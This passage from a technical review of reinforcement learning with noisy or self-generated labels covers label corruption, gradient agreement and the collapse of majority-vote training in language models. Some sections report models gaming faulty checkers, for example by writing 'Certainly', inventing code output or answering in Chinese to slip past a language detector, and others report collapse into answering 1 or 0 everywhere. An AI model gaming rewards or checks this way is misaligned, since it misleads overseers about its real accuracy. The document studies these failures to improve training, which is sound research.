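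To test this, they varied Llama's training before reinforcement learning. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on examples with the reasoning written out. This model improved with reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were corrupted, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version didn't. Training on the reasoning examples without the mathematical text gave no meaningful improvement at that level of corruption. So a model's tolerance of wrong labels seems to depend largely on what it learned beforehand, though the earlier training also changed much besides how well the model's reasoning supported its answers.

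### Less tolerance than earlier studies suggested

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from the wrong labels that had raised a Qwen model's score in Shao and colleagues' experiment. In a sample of 20, 8 were actually correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and the checking software had missed some answers that were equivalent to the gold label. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers, a second model to compare them, and manual checks on samples. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with labels that were really wrong.

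Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these labels than when trained on clean ones, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. Training on these labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and clean labels, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. The drop at 10% is small enough to be chance, since they scored one deterministic attempt per question and some of the tests are short, but the upward trend is less likely to be chance.

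The model earned rewards 149% higher on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", the same problem Arazo and colleagues described in image classifiers. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained one when both had several attempts at each.

Zhu and Kang then studied human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries meant to answer them. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 randomly sampled pairs. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original pairs than after training on the corrected ones.

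The two studies conflict less than it appears from their headlines. Rahman and colleagues mainly tested whether the gains survived, while Zhu and Kang measured the gap from clean training. Both findings can hold because a run can keep most of its gain and still finish several points behind a clean run.

### Labels that the model never matches

A wrong label can affect a GRPO update only if at least one rollout matches it. If none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of label active and the second inactive.

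Inactive labels still reduce the gains from training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were inactive, but only to 36.1% when half were. Labels that the model matches only rarely may make it worse. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, the model ended up below its starting score. One possible reason is that GRPO gives a very large advantage to a lone match. In a group of 16, a single rollout that matches the random number by chance has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

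With half the labels wrong, Yang and colleagues saw that the model's majority answers at first became more accurate on the mislabelled questions at about the same rate as on the clean ones. Later the mislabelled questions fell behind. To explain the early progress, they model a contest between two forces. Let w be the share of wrong labels, C the average strength of the push from a clean question, N the average strength of the push from a mislabelled one, and κ a measure of how much learning carries over between questions. The correct answers gain ground on the mislabelled questions as long as

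$$\kappa\,(1-w)\,C > w\,N, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w < \frac{\kappa C}{\kappa C + N}$$

If the two pushes are equally strong and κ is 0.5, the limit is one third. But the theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, so it doesn't cover false majorities.

### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Some studies corrupt the checker's verdicts instead of the labels. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker by two error rates, the chance f₊ of rewarding a wrong answer and the chance f₋ of rejecting a right one. If the mistakes are random, the theory predicts learning when

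$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

is positive and collapse when it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues that partly fits. When they flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips, and at 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

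Real checkers tend to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and a model can learn to exploit it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals, using checkers with deliberate errors. One checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. The model still worked out most sums properly in the "Certainly" run, but in the "python" run it wrote code and made up the output.

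Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. They first accepted near misses both above and below the correct answer, then only those on one side. The one-sided checkers accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but harmed the models more, especially one of the two. Egashira and colleagues suggest that these checkers pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate across all questions.

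Rejecting correct answers did less harm. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other model got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a general explanation of why some errors matter much more than others. In their account, the behaviour of majority-vote training depends on the whole batch of questions, because each update to the model is the sum of the gradients from all the questions in the batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives a direction in which to adjust the model.

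Suppose one computes this sum twice from the same rollouts, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. Any question whose vote is correct contributes the same gradient to both sums, so the two can differ only because of questions with a wrong vote. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + M$$

The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. M is the misdirection, the part at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection moves the model somewhere that the gold labels would not have taken it. If R is the length of M divided by the length of the gold update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

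$$\cos = \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + R^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The size of R depends on how the errors from different questions add up:

1. Take B vectors of length ℓ. The squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths plus the inner product of every vector with every other.
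2. If a is the average cosine between two different vectors, the squared length is therefore

$$B\ell^2\big[1 + (B-1)\,a\big]$$

3. If the directions are unrelated, a is zero and the sum has length ℓ√B. A hundred such errors push only ten times as hard as one.
4. If the vectors share a direction, a is positive. Once B is well above 1/a, the second term dominates, and the length of the sum grows in proportion to B.
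5. Gold gradients share a direction to some extent, because a change that helps with one problem tends to help with others. In a large batch, the gold signal therefore grows like B while unrelated errors grow like √B, so their ratio keeps falling. Errors with a shared direction grow as fast as the signal, and no batch is large enough to remove them.

When a share w of the questions have wrong votes, the same steps give

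$$R^2 = w\,\frac{\ell_e^2}{\ell_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(wB-1)\,a_e}{1+(B-1)\,a_g}$$

where e marks the errors and g the gold gradients. For example, suppose that 40% of the votes are wrong, the errors are as long as the gold gradients, and the average cosine between gold gradients is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated | R if errors are as aligned as gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
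| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Random mistakes by a checker are the simplest case. If each reward r is flipped with probability f, its expected value is (1 − 2f)r + f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant f, and what remains is (1 − 2f) times the gold reward. Flipping 20% of the rewards should therefore shorten the expected update by 40% without turning it. The factor 1 − 2f is also the value of J when both error rates equal f. (This argument leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

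### Comparing the two updates

To test their account, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, so they could recompute the update for any reward on the same responses. Most of a gradient is specific to its question, so even two gold updates differ a lot when they come from different sets of questions. The cosine between them ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across the five models tested.

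They corrected for this by splitting the questions in half. X is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y is the cosine between the two gold updates, and Z is the cosine between the two majority-vote updates. The corrected cosine, X/√(YZ), estimates how well majority-vote and gold updates would agree if the batch were unlimited. For Llama-3.2-3B it is 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

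| Model | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The votes in these batches were often wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was correct on only 34% of the questions. But the gradient errors had almost no direction in common. On questions with a false majority, the average cosine was 0.0066 between gold gradients and 0.0002 between errors, and the figure for errors was no higher than a random reward produced.

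A wrong label has little influence on the model's output on its own question. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions in the first batch whose majority answer was wrong, and the majority-vote update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

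These comparisons leave out some of the hardest questions. When no rollout in a group is right, the gold gradient is zero and can't be compared, so the main analysis of Qwen3-4B-Base used 164 of 256 questions. Including the rest barely changed the corrected cosine, which was 0.985, but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The correction estimates the result for an unlimited batch, while a real update still contains the extra noise. The intervals for the Llama models are also wide enough to allow a noticeable difference in direction.

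### The same error rate with different results

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted gold rewards in two ways, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one test they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped a similar share based on length, taking the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Reward | Share that differs from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
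|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Length-rule flips | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Length-rule flips | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Length-rule flips | 31.4% | −0.129 |

When 20% of rewards are flipped at random, the expected update still points in the gold direction. Flipping the same share by the length rule removes most of that agreement, and at about 31% the update points slightly away from gold. The length rule is so harmful because it pushes the model in the same direction, toward shorter answers, on every question.

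A learned reward model scored 0.982, and the confidence reward from Intuitor scored 0.969 after a correction for response length. Both favor certain kinds of response on every question, but the damage was small. On the two Llama models, the confidence reward scored only 0.76 to 0.79. The average cosine between errors doesn't predict the damage by itself. It was higher for the reward model (0.054) than for the 20% length rule (0.043), although the reward model agreed with gold far better. The damage also depends on the size of the errors and on whether their shared direction leads away from the gold update.

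Training can give a worse result even when the gradient's direction is intact. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in a study by Plesner and colleagues, randomly flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The errors never fully cancel in a batch of ordinary size, and with a weaker signal, training can end before the model reaches its potential.

### What happened during training

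Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold rewards. Both runs used the same 256 questions at each step, with 16 rollouts per question. By step 20, the majority-vote update delivered 98% of the gold update and deviated from it by about 14 degrees. The comparison was much less clear at step 10, where even gold updates agreed poorly with one another. The researchers have no explanation for this.

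The held-out test used the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% expected from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 initially correct majority answers became wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

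Gold labels still produced a better model. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. Training on majority votes achieved about 90% of the gold run's improvement in single-attempt accuracy, but only about a quarter of its improvement in maj@64. The majority-vote labels mostly helped the model give its majority answer on the first try.

Small errors may also build up from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than if the steps' errors had pointed in unrelated directions. If the average cosine stayed constant, the formula for adding vectors implies that this correlation would begin to dominate the total error after about 33 steps. From then on, the accumulated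 error would grow as fast as the accumulated signal instead of shrinking relative to it. The training runs lasted 26 steps, too few to show whether this happens.

Wilson and colleagues trained only this model, which belongs to a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They also measured raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before updating the model. The evidence for agreement is therefore much stronger for single updates than for whole training runs.

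### Which errors should be dangerous

The sharpening theorem fits the single-problem experiments well because the question's own gradient is the entire update. In a large and varied batch, gradients from other questions can overturn a false majority. Sharpening still occurred in the batch experiment, where the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points during majority-vote training but stayed at 9 to 10 in the gold run. The small gain in maj@64 also suggests that the starting vote remained close to a practical ceiling.

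If the batch account is right, shared misconceptions should be especially harmful. A model that habitually reads "at least one" as "exactly one" would make related mistakes on many probability questions, and its votes would reward the same misreading each time. Adding more such questions would strengthen the error along with the signal. Wilson and colleagues expect gold labels to be most valuable in subjects with widely held misconceptions, though they haven't tested this in such a subject. Egashira and colleagues' one-sided checker provides some support, since it pushed every answer the same way and did more harm despite making fewer errors at the start.

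Training repeatedly on the same questions should also be risky, because a question's error may point in a similar direction each time. Rahman and colleagues used 2,048 questions and trained for 496 updates of 64 questions each, so the model saw each question about 15 times. This may help explain why Llama did badly with half its labels corrupted, although majority-vote updates matched gold updates in both Llama models that Wilson and colleagues measured. TTRL doesn't fit this prediction well, because most models improved even though it went over the 30 questions of AIME 2024 many times.

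TTRL takes a new vote at every step, whereas Rahman and colleagues kept their wrong labels fixed. Wilson and colleagues found that this difference matters even when label accuracy is almost the same. At step 20, they relabelled the model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These older labels were correct on 33% of questions and delivered 63% of the gold update, while the current model's votes were correct on 35% and delivered 98%.

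## Long training runs and the collapse of self-generated labels

Wilson and colleagues' model received almost the same updates from majority votes as from gold labels, but they stopped training after 26 steps. Other researchers have trained for hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand. In these longer runs, accuracy often rises about as fast as with gold labels and then falls, while the rollouts increasingly agree with one another.

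### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues call their method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Like TTRL, it takes a new majority vote at every step and rewards the rollouts that match it. But SRT mostly trains on one set of problems and tests on others, so a higher score means the model got better at problems it hadn't practised. Each step used 16 questions, with 32 rollouts per question. The updates used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other 31 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

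They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. They tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. On MATH and the older AIME problems, SRT's best scores matched those from gold labels, within the margin of error. On DAPO, SRT at first improved as quickly as the gold-label run, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy the gold-label run eventually reached. Its accuracy then fell, while the gold-label run kept improving slowly. At its peak, SRT had roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets, though the votes may not account for the whole gain, because models from this family also improve with random rewards.

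The decline on DAPO didn't come from seeing the same problems too often. At 16 questions per step, the model had worked through only 6,400 to 9,600 of the problems when its accuracy peaked, so it started to get worse before finishing a single pass. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes. By the same count, Wilson and colleagues' 26 steps of 256 questions come to 6,656, so they may have measured only the phase in which SRT was still improving too. (This is a rough comparison, since SRT made many more updates, each from fewer questions.)

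At about the same step, the self-generated reward jumped, the model's distance from the original model rose sharply, and test accuracy fell abruptly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the older AIME problems.

### What a collapsed model writes

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the SRT model answered 1 to every question, with a few stray words or symbols around it. One question was how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but the model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Since all the rollouts ended in 1, they all got the full reward.

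This can happen even when the reasoning remains coherent. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions using majority votes as labels, and printed two of its rollouts from step 846. In one, the model had to find how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a given concentration. It correctly multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it correctly derived the top speed of a wheel as τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because the other rollouts in their groups had also answered 0.

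GRPO can't bring the model back from this state. When every rollout for a question answers 0, the model learns nothing from it. If a single rollout gives the correct answer, 68.4 grams, the update strongly penalizes that answer.

Agreement can also approach 100% without a single answer taking over. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its votes were almost all wrong from the beginning. The share of rollouts that agreed with the vote climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. This is a clear example of agreement rising without correctness, but it's weak evidence that training destroyed an ability, because the model had so little accuracy to lose.

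A milder outcome is a plateau. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and found that agreement rose much faster with majority votes than with gold labels. Once agreement reached its upper limit, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off too, having risen from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on gold labels reached 62.7%, but this overstates their advantage, because a model trained on the answers to 30 test questions can memorise them. On MATH-500, which has more questions to memorise, the gap was smaller but still about 10 points (80.4% against 90.8%).

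### Five intrinsic rewards on the same problems

The collapse under SRT might have been specific to that method or its settings. To check, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with different sampling temperatures, update batch sizes, Kullback–Leibler penalty strengths and numbers of rollouts. With majority votes as labels, accuracy at first matched or exceeded accuracy with gold labels, then fell while the self-generated reward kept rising. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable combination they found, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

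They also compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, tuning the settings of each one separately.

| Reward | What it favours | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The group's most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Uneven next-token probabilities, averaged over the rollout | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
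| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain the last three failures quite well. Multiplying probabilities penalises every additional token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores about 0.00003. Averaging instead rewards padding, because easily predicted tokens improve the average. If 100 tokens of working have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to about 0.13 without improving the mathematics.

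He et al. suggest that using the average log-probability would make the probability reward less biased towards short answers. But that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward in their own comparison, and training with it ended in repetition. The change would therefore probably replace the bias towards short answers with repetition.

Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer. Self-certainty was about as stable in these runs and did not collapse within one pass through the data. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, however, self-certainty led to collapse in every combination of model and subject, after only about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. The separate tuning may explain some of this difference, and the two teams also used different models.

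### Why small question sets hold up better

He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO with majority votes as labels, always for 600 steps of 32 questions. Smaller subsets were safer than larger ones, even though their questions were repeated more often. This suggests that repeated exposure to wrong labels is not the main danger.

| Problems in the training set | Times the model saw each problem | Outcome |
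|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

They repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the pattern held. This counts against the prediction from the gradient experiments that repeating the same questions many times should be especially risky. It also helps explain why TTRL could train on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for so long.

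The likely reason is that, with a small set, the rollouts on each of the 32 problems eventually all agree, so the advantages become zero and training more or less stops. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they applied SRT to AIME 2024. The model's rollouts came to agree on nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. With a large set, each step brings problems on which the rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. It then repeatedly reinforces any habit that produces agreement on every problem, such as always answering 1.

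He et al. think that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, whereas training on a large set changes it generally. After 600 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They expected the larger set to produce more divergence, but they measured it on the training problems, and a twofold difference seems small when one model is stable and the other has collapsed.

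Their most surprising run used 32 problems on which the vote was almost always wrong. They chose these by sampling 64 answers per problem from the starting model and keeping problems where a wrong answer won with more than 40% of the votes. During training they took votes from only eight rollouts, so one or two labels were correct in a few early steps, but none were after step 100. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC went up.

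The wrong labels can't have taught the model the right answers. It may have learned to present its answers better or to finish them within the length limit, or training may have strengthened good preferences on other problems. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help distinguish these possibilities.

The single-problem runs provide some evidence for stronger preferences. In these runs, training changed the model's answer on only 3 of the 25 problems, each time following the most confident rollout. On two of them, the model's usual answer was wrong but its most confident rollout was usually right, and training corrected the answer. On the third, the most confident rollout kept switching between right and wrong, and training changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

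The two corrected problems were also the ones He and colleagues used to show that training on one problem with mostly wrong pseudo-labels can correct answers to other problems. All six of those runs corrected both, but the model was probably already close to the right answers, and we can't tell from two favourable problems how often this happens.

### Self-play never runs out of questions

In self-play, a proposer model writes questions and a solver model, often a copy of the proposer, tries to answer them. Absolute Zero uses an interpreter to supply the correct answers, while *R-Zero* (2025) uses majority votes. According to He and colleagues, R-Zero's solver learns from the vote over its own rollouts, and its proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver is about 50% confident. A penalty for repetition encourages the proposer to write varied questions.

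This arrangement removes the protection that a small set offers. When the solver becomes consistent on one kind of question, the proposer earns less reward for it and must find another on which the rollouts disagree. This is a sensible way to keep questions challenging, but it also selects the questions on which a vote is least reliable. When the rollouts split between two answers, the proposer's reward doesn't depend on whether the correct answer has half the votes, slightly fewer than half, or none.

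Label accuracy should tend to fall over successive rounds, because questions have to get harder to keep the improving solver's confidence near 50%, and false majorities are more common on hard questions. Absolute Zero also targets questions that its solver sometimes fails, but its interpreter still gives the correct answer when most of the rollouts are wrong.

Two related systems described by He and colleagues change how the proposer is rewarded. SeRL filters proposed questions without rewarding the proposer, and CPMobius rewards a "coach" for changes in the performance of the "player" it sets tasks for. Neither change gives the solver outside evidence about whether its majority answer is right.

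### Which models fail

Weak models have the most to gain from better training, but their majority votes are the least reliable labels. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 base model with gold labels, majority votes and the self-certainty reward. They trained the models on math problems and included programming in the tests.

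| Model | MATH-500: start / gold / votes / self-certainty | LiveCodeBench: start / gold / votes / self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 / 33.8 / 0.0 / 20.8 | 0.0 / 0.6 / 0.0 / 0.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 / 57.4 / 53.6 / 47.0 | 0.1 / 2.4 / 2.5 / 4.9 |
| 3B | 54.2 / 64.4 / 63.8 / 59.6 | 5.2 / 7.7 / 8.0 / 7.8 |
| 7B | 58.2 / 73.8 / 73.6 / 72.2 | 4.1 / 9.9 / 8.7 / 12.5 |

The smallest model lost all its accuracy on MATH-500 when trained with majority-vote labels, although it improved by 10 points with gold labels. Early in training, its groups of rollouts often contained no correct answer, so the vote could not produce a correct label. Harder training problems worsened its results. It did best with only the two easiest of five difficulty levels and nearly collapsed once the training set included the fourth.

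A low starting score doesn't always mean that a model is weak, however. The 1.5B model began at 3.8% on MATH-500, far below the smallest model, and still reached 53.6% with majority votes. It had scored 55.3% on GSM8K before any training, so it could do some mathematics. Its low score on MATH-500 probably came from the format of its answers, which training can fix quickly. Success seems to depend on whether the right answer is common among the answers that a program can read.

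For the three larger models, training on mathematics without gold labels improved LiveCodeBench scores about as much as training with gold labels did, or more. This result is encouraging but limited, because it shows transfer from mathematics and doesn't test training on programming questions with self-generated labels. Voting on programs is awkward because two programs can do the same job with little code in common, so one would have to run them and compare their outputs.

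Model size only partly explains which models collapse. Rahman and colleagues trained several models with majority votes on 1,024 problems, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without later collapsing, and it did so in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same architecture but lacks the extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining, and it collapsed on science. Qwen2.5-3B, which is twice as large, improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

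Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than model size here. But the caveat about random rewards also applies, so Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's success may make its votes look better than they were.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, with five models and six benchmarks. They reported each model's accuracy at the end of training instead of its peak accuracy, because someone without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop. TTRL collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of these were on AIME 2025, with models that started at 0.8% and 0.3%. The third was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it started much higher, at 43.5%.

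In these results, small training sets did not always prevent collapse. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but its small size didn't help models that could solve hardly any of them. The confidence reward RENT, which penalises entropy, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 83 problems of AMC, where the model had started at 34.3%. He and colleagues tested small sets only with majority votes, so their result may not apply to confidence rewards.

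### The step at which a model collapses

Some models train longer than others before they collapse, so He and colleagues measure the time to collapse with the Model Collapse Step. This is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% when a model trains on majority votes. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those a gold label would give. It can fall that low only when almost every rollout gives the same wrong answer.

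The hypothesis is that a model whose preferences are mostly right should train longer before collapsing and benefit more from ordinary training with gold labels. In tests on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO with gold labels. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of untapped ability.

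The test also takes fairly little compute. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that all seven tests needed 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for a full training run on each model. The test also works with multiple-choice questions, unlike pass@k, which soon becomes perfect as k grows even if a model is guessing among four options.

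The correlation comes from only seven models, and the steps fall into two clusters, one below 25 and the other above 110. Much of it could come from the difference between good and bad starting models, which might be obvious without the test. He and colleagues say that the measure needs no gold labels, but reward accuracy, as they define it, compares each reward with the gold one. One might instead watch for the sudden jump in agreement that Shafayat and colleagues saw, though nobody has shown that this would rank models equally well.

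A separate comparison suggests that supervised training before the run can delay or prevent collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a reward accuracy near zero by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version with further supervised training improved at first and collapsed later. The two models without the extra training had more varied output before the run, so variety alone didn't protect them.

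### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models fail. Llama learned less than Qwen, even though Llama's solutions to its training problems were more diverse. Diversity might be expected to help, since a model that tries only one approach has little to choose from.

They settled on reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written reasoning supports the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. OpenAI's o3 model read each rollout and rated its reasoning as aligned with the answer, partly aligned or misaligned. A rollout that derives 68.4 grams and then answers 0 would count as misaligned. This rating distinguished Llama from Qwen in mathematics, and they concluded from it that Llama was memorising answers.

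The pattern was less tidy in other subjects. In science, nearly all models had a high share of aligned rollouts, and on the algorithmic graph tasks, Llama and Qwen had similar shares. To separate the models there, Rahman and colleagues had to measure the diversity of the aligned rollouts only. They grouped rollouts by strategy and computed

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1}$$

where K is the number of groups and H is the entropy of the groups' shares. This score measures how evenly the rollouts are spread over the strategies, and takes no account of how many strategies there are. Two equally common strategies score 1, and so do ten. It's an odd choice for a measure of how widely a model explores, and it makes the combined predictor less convincing than the simple one was for mathematics.

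The o3 ratings look usable, though not precise. Two other judge models agreed with them reasonably well (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this check covered only 16 rollouts.

A better test is to change the model's reasoning and see whether training then works. Rahman and colleagues did this with the Llama-3.2-3B models they had prepared for the label-corruption test, this time using majority votes as the reward. They had prepared the models by training them on 43,500 mathematics problems with either long written reasoning or only the final solutions, after first training some of them on the extra mathematical text.

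Among the models trained on the reasoning, the base model improved modestly and the one with extra mathematical text improved much more. The models trained only on solutions didn't improve substantially, even with the extra text, and neither did Meta's instruction-tuned version. Training on the reasoning also raised the share of aligned rollouts.

This is good evidence that preparation matters, but it doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause. Studying thousands of worked solutions probably also helps a model solve more problems, which alone would make its votes more accurate. Llama also received outside supervision before it learned from its own votes, because Rahman and colleagues prepared it only with reasoning that ended in the correct answer.

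### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, at least for intrinsic rewards that push a model beyond what it already knows. Their argument is good, because a model that gives the same answer to everything earns the maximum reward for agreement, and none of the tuning they tried prevented collapse in their long runs. But they did nearly all of that tuning on one small base model and one difficult set of problems, and several other runs ended without a collapse.

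Problem difficulty seems to have a large effect on whether accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. Three passes took as many steps as one pass through the full set, during which accuracy had peaked about halfway or earlier. When the model trained on the easy third, accuracy didn't fall, and it reached roughly the level of gold-label training on all of DAPO. Picking the problems by the size of the majority worked as well as picking them by true accuracy. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems was also stable.

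The model may again have avoided collapse because little disagreement was left to train on. The self-generated reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so a shortcut could add little to it. Shafayat and colleagues accept that the model might still have collapsed with more training. A run that ends without collapse can't rule that out, so the evidence that this kind of training never leads to collapse is no better than the evidence that it always does.

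Another of their experiments suggests that changing labels during training is a large part of the problem. They took one vote from the starting model on each question and kept those labels fixed. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's. Fixed labels differ from question to question, so a model that always answers 1 loses most of its reward. But they can't improve along with the model, which was a clear disadvantage in Wilson and colleagues' comparison of old and current votes. Current votes may give better labels early in training but be more likely to cause collapse later.

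The remaining way to avoid the collapse is to stop training before it happens. In the SRT run on DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so any of the tests could have been used to choose when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of DAPO with its gold labels, about 170 problems, was enough to choose a stopping point close to the best one. But a model stopped there reaches only about three quarters of the accuracy that longer training with gold labels achieved.

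## Trials of automatic safeguards against wrong pseudo-labels

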